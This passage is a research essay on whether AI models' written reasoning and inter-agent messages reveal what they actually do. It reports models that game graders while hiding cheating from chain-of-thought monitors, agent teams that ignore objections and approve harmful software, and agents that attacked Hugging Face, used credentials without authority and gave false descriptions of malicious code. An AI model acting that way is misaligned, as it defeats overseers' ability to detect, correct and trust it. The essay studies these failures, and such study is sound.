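Both models are old, but experiments by Gema, Bürger and their colleagues showed that newer ones still leave out influences. How often they do so depends heavily on the setting. The reasoning of a Google model discussed below initially included almost nine in ten of the shortcuts it took, perhaps because the model had to work many of them out in writing.

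*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a test that needs no planted cue. The researchers restarted GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from longer and longer portions of its own reasoning on graduate-level science questions. They looked for any stretch of text that changed the probability of its eventual answer by at least 10 percentage points. Only 41.9 percent of the reasoning texts contained such a stretch. In the others, the influence may have been spread over many small steps, or the answer may have been mostly fixed before the model began to write.

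### Why a reward for the text can leave the behaviour alone

Training can make a model's text less faithful and less monitorable. Monitorability is how well a reader can use that text to predict or detect what the model does. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal a shortcut without explaining why the model took it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely. Suppose the payments company trains its worker agent to fix bugs and gives one point when the tests pass. Some attempts pass by a shortcut that satisfies the tests and leaves the bug in place. The company doesn't want this, so it adds a second grader that reads the reasoning and takes the point away if the worker mentions a shortcut. With invented numbers, 100 attempts might look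 like this:

| Attempt | Number | Points | Compared with the average of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 10 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 60 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Tests fail | 20 | 0 | −0.2 |

Mentioned shortcuts become rarer, but this doesn't show that the worker takes fewer shortcuts, because the graders can't tell a real fix from an unmentioned shortcut and training encourages both equally. Real fixes may take over on easy bugs, but on bugs that the worker can hardly ever fix, only unmentioned shortcuts regularly score. This can happen without any intent to hide them, since the graders reject shortcuts that the worker mentions and reward those it doesn't.

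In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration that training can remove signs of cheating from a model's written reasoning. Their reasoning model cheated on coding tasks and often wrote openly that it was doing so. When they penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged, the model cheated less at first. With more training, it went back to cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed this.

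Penalties and rewards for text don't always have this effect. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) classifies them by how they relate to the reward for the result. In the bug example the two conflict, because the worker gains a point by taking the shortcut and loses it by mentioning the shortcut. They would be aligned if the worker earned extra for writing out a diagnosis it needs to fix the bug, and independent if the extra reward were only for layout. The paper found that monitorability suffers when the two rewards conflict.

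Developers may not be able to tell in advance which case they have. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly lowered its monitorability score on the science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, even though a reward for brevity looks as harmless as one for layout. The score combines another model's ratings of how complete the reasoning is and how easily a person could follow it.

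### An accidental penalty at Google

In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had penalized a model's reasoning by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant for taking shortcuts had also applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

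Over the training run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty reduced suspicious words much more than admissions and didn't reduce shortcuts at all. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

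Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although it is a single comparison between small runs. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has made the same mistake, and published an investigation of accidentally graded reasoning in May.

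### When nobody grades the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders does not fully protect that reasoning from the effects of training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the final output but favoured the wrong behaviour, and trained copies with the correct reward for comparison. The models given the wrong reward learned the wrong behaviour, showing it in at least 59 percent of cases on a coding task and at least 93 percent on the other two tasks. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of these cases on average.

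One of the tasks closely resembles a reviewer agent's work. The model received two answers that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model, and had to divide its preference between them. Training rewarded it for favouring the Gemini answer. All three models learned to do so almost every time, but their reasoning rarely discussed where the answers came from. A stronger monitor caught no more cases, because the reasoning contained little evidence of the bias. If a reviewer agent at the payments company learned to favour one supplier's code, its reasoning could show equally little sign of it.

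On another task, models reasoned about how to stay within a word limit, then wrote up to three times that many words. The coding task rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others, and in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt suggest that models reason mainly about what is in the prompt, while training changes how they behave. This can happen even when the prompt and the reward don't conflict. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so that long answers no longer broke an instruction, monitorability got worse for two of the three models.

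Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found a similar effect on two of their three main tasks. In one, a model worked on hard mathematics problems, and a faulty grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the other, it translated theorems into a formal language, and the grader checked only the grammar, so a meaningless statement could pass. On both tasks the model learned to exploit the fault, and a monitor reading its reasoning became much less accurate, even though the reward was not based on the reasoning. The model often wrote what looked like a genuine solution, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the fault.

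Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. On the third, a coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps and then returned to cheating, as Baker's model had.

The reasoning remained easy to read. A judge model rated how easily a person could follow it, and the average was at least 3.9 out of 4 under every reward on every task. On the mathematics problems, the reward for satisfying the monitor also made the reasoning look more thorough, raising its completeness rating from 2.1 to 3.3. But the reasoning became less informative about whether the model was exploiting the loophole, and the monitor's accuracy fell.

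### How much a monitor can learn from reasoning

Anwar and colleagues also work out what reasoning must contain for monitoring to help at all. They use conditional mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another for someone who already knows a third. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output, and *Y* the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the output cheats. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

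0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

If the reasoning carries no information about cheating beyond what is in the prompt, the right-hand side is zero and no monitor can benefit from reading it. Otherwise the limit is loose. It allows a gain of 10 percentage points from only 0.1² / 2 = 0.005 units of information, while the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 units.

It isn't enough for the reasoning to be informative about the output in general, because that information has two parts:

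I(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + I(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The last term covers everything about the output except the property of interest. Reasoning that reveals how a program will name its variables, but not whether the program cheats, adds only to that term. So reasoning that a model needs for its task must be informative about the output, but it may not be informative about the property an overseer cares about.

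Real monitors do worse than the ideal one. They may misread the reasoning, or they may correctly identify what the model is about to do but fail to recognize it as cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect the second problem to cause most failures with current models. A better monitor would help with these failures, but not in Yan and Hewitt's judging task, where the information was missing.

### Training the reasoning to match the output

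Anwar and colleagues' remedy rewards reasoning from which the output is easier to predict. For each task, the model produces a group of attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The extra reward for an attempt is

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | reasoning) over the whole group]

Suppose the model makes four attempts. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is log 1 = 0. Stock phrases that would fit any answer therefore get no reward. The calculation doesn't need a monitor or a list of forbidden behaviours.

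With this reward added, the monitor stayed accurate on all three tasks, even though the model was still rewarded for satisfying it. The model learned to stop cheating on the coding task, never started cheating on the mathematics problems, and cheated less on the theorems.

The new reward also scores text, so a model might learn to satisfy it without writing more informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator preferred reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to 55.1 percent. A judge model classified only about 1 percent of the texts as deliberate attempts to exploit the grading, and the instruction had a modest effect on the measured information.

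*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same idea as a repair, applied after other training has done the damage. It concentrates on the least informative reasoning and adds a limit on how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning may change, so that the model can't easily give old words new meanings. One test began with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while satisfying a monitor:

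| Training applied to the model | Answers that cheat | Correct answers | Cheating answers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| The full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The method without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| A reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the full method, the monitor caught many more cheats and raised few extra false alarms. The last row shows that longer reasoning alone would not have done this. The monitor still missed more than six in ten of the remaining cheats.

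Most of the benefit came from the model cheating less. Before the repair, about 85 of every 100 answers were cheats that the monitor missed, and afterwards about 17 were. If only the detection rate had improved, 54 would have remained, and if only the cheating had fallen, 26 would have. The researchers found that the model had mostly switched to reasoning that already led it to write correct programs. Less cheating is good for users, but an auditor would want to know how much more the model reveals about the cheating that continues, and that gain was smaller.

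The method also recovered only part of the lost monitorability in the model trained to be brief: 56.3 percent of the loss on the science questions, 42.4 percent on a broad knowledge test and 23.6 percent on competition mathematics. These figures are from the more heavily compressed version of the model, which kept most of its reduction in length. The paper's abstract puts the recovery at "most or all" of the loss.

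The remaining test used a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects by reading invented documents. Some of the documents described a monitor that checked reasoning for signs of concealment, and warned that the model could be shut down. The model's text became less revealing even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and nobody had graded the model's reasoning. This supports the prediction that text can drift when a model has merely learned that someone checks it. The repair reduced the model's rate of denying defects from 55.6 to 24.5 percent and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5 to 93.1 percent. Before any training, the model denied defects 0.7 percent of the time.

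Yan and Hewitt's remedy mainly improves detection. They asked a language model to study the training run and describe what the reward seemed to favour. Then they repeated the training with that description in half of the prompts, so that the model learned to mention the real objective. The monitor then flagged 85 percent of the bad behaviour, up from 18 percent, but the behaviour itself fell only from 87 to 79 percent of cases. The method also produced false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task. A company could use it to discover that a reviewer is biased, but would then have to correct the reward.

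### Models are gaining control over their reasoning

A model can tailor its written reasoning to a reader only if it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control as a safeguard. By November, the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control, and that stronger base models and some changes in architecture let models solve more problems without writing anything down. Control over the chain of thought and the ability to solve problems without one are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

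The trend isn't uniform across companies. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any newer model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet. OpenAI's Astra model is also the subject of a dispute. Safety researchers say it reasons less in visible text, as Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which had asked developers to consider how their decisions affect what monitors can read.

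A model with more control over its written reasoning doesn't necessarily use that control. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Testing whether a model can suppress information therefore doesn't show how often it does so unprompted, but it does show whether the model has an ability that training could reinforce.

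### Is this ceremonial compliance?

The cases in which someone graded the reasoning closely fit the sociological pattern, in which an outsider rewards a form, the form spreads, and the work continues much as before. Baker's model produced reasoning that satisfied the monitor, much as Gujarat's auditors produced readings just under the legal limit. In both cases, the people rewarding acceptable text could not see what it was supposed to describe.

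But ceremonial compliance in an office usually involves people who know that the form and the work differ. A clinician in Garfinkel's study could have told a trusted colleague what had really happened to a patient. With a trained model, there may be no one who can give that account, because the model's answers come from the same training and the people who designed the reward may not know what the model learned from it. Selection among attempts during training is enough to produce a gap between written and real reasons, even without intent. Some models may still conceal their reasons deliberately, but text that hides the real reasons is poor evidence of this on its own.

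In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, which had no grader of the reasoning, the models' behaviour moved towards the reward while their reasoning stayed with the task as the prompt described it. This is more like the drift of Snook's helicopter crews than ceremony. Hiding the reasoning from graders should help with ceremony, as it apparently did at Google, but it does not correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

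### From private reasoning to messages between agents

None of these experiments tested the messages that agents send to one another. Messages seem likely to do worse than reasoning, because a company can hide reasoning from its graders, but messages are part of the output. Rating reports and reviews therefore regularly puts messages under the kind of pressure that reached Google's reasoning only by accident.

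Training a model to write acceptable-looking messages may also change its reasoning. Jacob Drori and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to produce acceptable-looking outputs can make its reasoning look acceptable too. Because the same model writes both, a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Harmless-looking reasoning also tends to precede harmless-looking output, so rewarding the output reinforces both.

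A message can influence its reader without revealing anything to a monitor, as one of Yan and Hewitt's checks shows. They gave reasoning from the models that had learned to exceed the word limit to an untrained model, which then also wrote answers that were too long. Nothing in the reasoning referred to exceeding the limit, but it listed more topics than an answer could cover within that limit. If a worker sent such a list to a colleague, the receiver link would hold and every sentence might look sensible, but an overseer could easily miss why the result was too long.

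The repairs may be harder to apply to teams. Both versions of the predictability reward compare many attempts at the same task, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* notes that this takes increasing amounts of compute when an agent works through many steps. The reward also makes text informative only about what the model will do, which is less than an auditor might hope for. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to the process behind that behavior. What a reviewer writes about clean code could perfectly predict the reviewer's approval, even if the real cause was the Friday deadline.

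## What happens to warnings and reviews inside agent teams?

An overseer reading an audit trail usually wants to know whether anyone objected and whether anyone checked. Several experiments tracked warnings and reviews through teams of agents without further training the models. The two main experiments measured the safety of the teams' finished work, not the accuracy of their records, so any conclusion about decoupling drawn from them is an inference.

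### Objections that never reach the final report

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, across 12 tasks. Each task set a business goal against the interests of the people affected. In ten of them, the team acted as a consultancy, answering client requests modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. One client, a bank, wanted more profit from lending and noted that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and minority communities who refinanced or paid late. Specialist agents emailed one another, and a communications director agent wrote the proposal. Other models then scored the proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

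With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on average, than the team's. Some of that gap came from the single agent refusing more often, since refusals earned very high ethics scores. Excluding all refusals narrowed the gap to 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also judged the team's to be less ethical.

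Some agents in the teams also refused or raised concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored these emails, stopped writing to the objectors and carried on with the agents who were still taking part. The communications director therefore worked mostly from contributions by agents who had not objected, and was less likely to write a refusal. An overseer who read all the stored emails could find the objections, but a client who read only the proposal would probably think the team had agreed.

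Other objections reached the proposal as caveats, which agents often added in response to a colleague's unethical suggestion. One proposal for the bank targeted areas with household incomes below $45,000. Because some agents had raised ethical concerns, it also advised the bank to prepare "comprehensive business justification documentation" to defend itself against regulators. Turning a warning about harm into a plan for paperwork to justify the harm comes close to ceremonial compliance, although the paperwork would have been the bank's, not the team's.

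The size of the gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and in one of the two software tasks, but stayed the same in the other software task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

### Disagreement that nobody voices

Agents can also keep an objection to themselves. Like the earlier experiment with planted false answers, *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' public and private answers in each round of a team discussion. It found that agents sometimes stated the majority's answer while privately giving another.

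The paper models such discussions with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability *c*. If it hides its disagreement, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. The third rate, *γ*, is how often open disagreement moves agents to the right answer, minus how often it moves them away from it. When only a few agents start with the right answer, each round multiplies their share by about

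1 − *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*γ*

The subtracted term represents agents who give up the right answer after hiding it, and the added term represents the net gain from agents who speak up. The right answer spreads only if the total is above 1, which requires *c* to be below

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, this threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55 percent. The correct minority grows by 16 percent per round in a team that hides 40 percent of its disagreements, and shrinks by 17 percent per round in a team that hides 70 percent.

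In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold. Agents hid disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Reasoning models hid disagreement less often than other models, but they privately adopted the majority's answer so readily that they were still above the threshold.

Hidden disagreement is harder to audit than an ignored email because the stored messages contain no objection. Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that the private answers are what the model believes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal states and found that agents still represented the premise behind their original answer after giving in to a majority. It doesn't treat this as belief either.

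Teams don't always lose correct minority views. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that a wrong consensus suppressed such a view in 2.6 to 6.4 percent of its audits, depending on the set of medical questions.

### What survives a chain of messages

A written warning may have to pass through several agents before it reaches one that can act on it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested such chains with handover briefs that each contained 12 invented facts, including owners, deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents in turn restated the whole brief, each seeing only the previous agent's message. Zeng compared free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and three structured formats.

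A strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six steps in every format. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61 and 82 percent, depending on the format. With the instruction to be exact, it kept 96 percent after the first step and 82 percent after the sixth. In JSON, a structured format that here had six fixed headings, it kept 80 percent after the first step and 75 percent after the sixth. The small model had trouble fitting the facts under the headings, but it then lost fewer of them in later steps than it did with the instruction to be exact.

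No format corrected errors. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along some of the small model's chains. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format, about as often as correct names did. An auditor who finds the same statement in six messages may therefore have found six copies of one mistake. Reviewers in an earlier experiment similarly copied wrong answers from the drafts they were checking.

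Zeng's agents had instructions to preserve everything, but most real handovers shorten the message. When *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* limited notes to 300 characters, most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. Asking writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. This matters for warnings because a problem may become clear only from several observations, and an early summary may drop the first one as unimportant.

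Rules seem especially easy to lose. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), agents handled cases under a bank's policy manual, and a coordinator saw only its subagents' written reports. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of policy facts rose from 0 percent with a single agent to 85 percent with a coordinator and subagents. It also describes a finding from *Facts Without Rules* (2026) that handover summaries kept facts but dropped the limits on how agents could use them.

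A warning can also stay in the message but no longer stop anyone. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handover note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

The researchers started with 1,296 cases in which a reviewer had correctly identified such a problem, then varied how the handover note presented it. When the note left the unresolved approval for someone to handle later, the warning lost its force in 76.7 percent of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent. When the note was compressed several times, the warning lost its force in 97.2 percent of cases, but the next agent chose a forbidden action in only 31.9 percent.

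In a separate test on damaged notes, restoring the full warning reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero. Telling the next agent to check for authorization reduced it to 1.6 percent, but 95.3 percent of the notes were still damaged. An overseer who looked only at the final action would have missed this damage, which could still mislead the next reader.

These percentages don't measure how often warnings fail in ordinary work, because Sun and colleagues chose how to rewrite the notes and told the next agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. But the experiment does show that searching an audit trail for mentions of a problem isn't enough to tell whether the team treated it as a reason to stop.

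### Checking every part and missing the whole

In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, coding agents had to approve one another's work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, an agent building a news recommender proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation. Its reviewer approved the strategy without comment, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

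The study also includes a team whose documentation contradicted its code. According to the documentation, the system would minimize misinformation, with a target of less than 20 percent of recommended articles. The code instead ranked articles higher when they looked more like misinformation, and 88 percent of the top 50 recommendations were misinformation. One agent had written the documentation and another the code, and neither caught the contradiction. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have been badly misled, but this single case doesn't show a lasting gap between records and work.

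Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams did worse and what helped. A manager agent divided a programming task into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not message one another. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

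No software could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even software that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Each team had to choose between the goals, and the researchers used a single agent's choice as the standard.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the software caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams scored about 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't infer how safe a team will be from how capable its model is, or from the team's results on one task.

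Another model then read the transcripts to find where the safety checks had failed. It recorded whether any agent ran the complete software on real data, saw it harm patients, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents who saw harm deflected the problem to a colleague, rationalized it as acceptable, or ignored it. On average across the five models, at least one agent on the team discovered harm in 27 percent of the sepsis runs and 7 percent of the recommender runs. With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, teams tested the complete software less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and tried less often to fix the harm they found. Across the experiments, agents in teams were also more likely than single agents to deflect, rationalize or ignore harm.

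Differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted statistically for 84 percent of the safety gap on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that this isn't a causal estimate, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and that result could be due to chance.

### Why a safety lead helped and reviews didn't

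The researchers tried three kinds of review on the sepsis task: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. Coders needed a reviewer's approval to finish their part. None of these arrangements reliably made teams perform as well as a single agent, and neither did telling reviewers to test the effect on the whole system and request changes if they had safety concerns.

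The team did best when one coder was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the sepsis score compared with the original team.

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
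| Safety specification | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 |
| Safety lead and specification | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 |
| One agent instead of a team | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 |

Since no score can exceed 100, a gain of 84.2 points means the original Mythos Preview teams caught at most about 16 percent of sepsis cases on average.

The lead and the specification seem to have worked in different ways. More testing, finding and fixing accounted for 76 percent of the lead's benefit, compared with 6 percent of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made coders more cautious within their own parts. On the recommender, combining the two was again the most reliable remedy, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

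This analysis did not include the reviews, so it doesn't show why they failed. One likely reason is that each reviewer was still judging a single submission and could only ask its author for changes, but the harm appeared when all eight parts ran together. The safety lead could run the whole system, find a fault in any part and fix it without asking another agent.

Reviews can still be useful when the reviewer tries to make the work fail. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes critics that tested a case the coding agent had overlooked and sent back a failure the agent could reproduce and repair. In one comparison, critics that examined the changes to the work improved results by 21.2 points, while critics that reviewed the record of the agent's run improved them by 13.2 points.

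### Does an approval show that someone checked the system?

In agent teams using Srinivasan and colleagues' review arrangements, every finished part had an approval, but the complete software was often less safe than what one agent built without any review.

The approvals may still have been true. Neither team experiment systematically compared what reviewers claimed with what they had done, or changed the approvals to see whether the outcome would change. The results also fit poorly with the prediction that approvals become formalities when reviewers can't affect the outcome. These reviewers could hold up any part until its author changed it, yet their reviews made little difference.

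One innocent explanation is that the agents kept to their assigned scope. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train models to follow specifications closely, and that an agent that acts outside its assignment can also cause harm. On this reading, the coder truthfully reports that its part is finished, and the reviewer truthfully approves that part. The records match the work, but the overseer mistakenly treats eight narrow approvals as a judgement of the whole.

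This reading explains a lot, but it doesn't easily explain one result from the sepsis task. The researchers also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, wherever it came from. This didn't reliably close the gap, even though it put the whole system within every coder's scope, whereas naming one agent usually helped. This pattern looks more like the diffuse responsibility found in human organizations.

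It fits even less well with a pattern the researchers defined for reading transcripts, in which an agent "saw the harm, said nothing, signed off". Such an agent could have reported the problem without touching anyone else's work. An action log could help distinguish these cases. If it shows that the agent never ran the complete system, the approval may have covered only the agent's own part. If it shows that the agent watched the software miss sepsis patients and then approved its part without mentioning them, the approval left out something the overseer needed to know.

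## What did the agents' messages in the Hugging Face incident show?

In the experiments described so far, researchers assigned agents their roles and channels of communication. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI organized themselves without anyone planning it. The company had launched tens of thousands of them to work alone on a benchmark that tests hacking skill, but about 1,200 found a way to leave notes for one another. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

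Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, so they could often compare a message with its writer's reasoning and its readers' next actions. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and most of the messages on the board were about getting a passing score anyway. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's grader worked.

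### Messages that governed what agents did

The agents divided the work among themselves. Some coordinated, some recruited volunteers, and some owned shared files that others were not supposed to change. They used fixed words such as HOLD, GO and VETO to control who could act. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

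Agents mostly obeyed the holds and vetoes on the board, but the investigators needed transcripts to establish this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, Cotra recalls that before the team matched messages to transcripts, the holds and vetoes could have been "weird play-acting".

In one case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It reasoned that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering and vetoed it. The first agent noted the veto and seems to have dropped the plan. The objection on the board matched the objecting agent's reasoning and apparently stopped the email from being sent. The scruple was narrow, though, since the agent that objected also played a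 leading part in the attack.

Another case involved a file that only one agent was allowed to change. The file disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A colleague had a copy but hesitated to upload it, and in its reasoning it weighed breaking the single-owner rule against leaving the file missing. It tested the copy and found a precedent in which another agent had waited before acting in an emergency. Then it announced a countdown to replacing the file, and replaced it after receiving no veto. When the owner returned, it thanked the colleague and resumed monitoring the file.

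Warnings also changed behaviour. After one agent volunteered for a risky experiment and never reported back, others warned everyone not to repeat it, and agents became much more careful about similar tests. Agents whose tests had set off false alarms posted corrections and apologies. When one agent confidently predicted a technical event that didn't happen, others quickly refuted its theory. A group that notices and corrects its errors this way is not decoupled in the sense used for human organizations.

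But these warnings were about threats to the group's own work. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, while others took their concerns to the board and treated it as the proper authority.

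### Approvals that gave nobody time to object

Agents sometimes followed the same conventions while leaving their colleagues almost no chance to respond. One agent posted a plan with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, noted that nobody had, and proceeded. On the board, this looks the same as the case of the missing file, with an announcement, a silence and an action. But the transcripts show that the agent in that case had looked for a reasonable way to respect a rule.

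Signatures had a similar weakness. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check the signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Some readers did check, but one agent asked itself whether it should verify a signature, observed that the message looked signed, and ran the script it had been asked to run. It then reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorization.

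This is a small example of ceremonial compliance. The report was literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that the agent had checked the signature. Wijk and colleagues describe one such case and don't estimate how many there were. Even a valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, because nothing outside the board confirmed who that was.

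Holds sometimes failed more openly. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold, and another found that someone had changed its shared files after it had told everyone to wait. Even when the agents followed the rules, the rules could distract them from asking whether they had any right to act. One agent obtained credentials for an outside computing service, saw that the board had no hold on their use, and concluded that it was free to see what they could access. It did not check whether it had any right to use them.

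### One account for peers and another for outsiders

Agents had good reason to write useful messages to their peers. They shared failures as well as successes, and several passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. The investigators saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Recruiters pressed them to do so. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it. A recruiter replied that the agent's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group. It seems to have decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

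The agents wrote differently for outsiders. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another described a malicious file as a test of a data format. These descriptions helped nobody do the work and were apparently meant to stop readers from looking more closely. This split between internal and outward text resembles the one Meyer and Rowan described, except that these descriptions were plainly false.

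The contrast has exceptions. At least one agent considered keeping a method off the board because wider use might lead someone to block it. The investigators also found few signs that agents planned to deceive people in general. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but mostly when a check blocked their next step.

### A grader that did not exist

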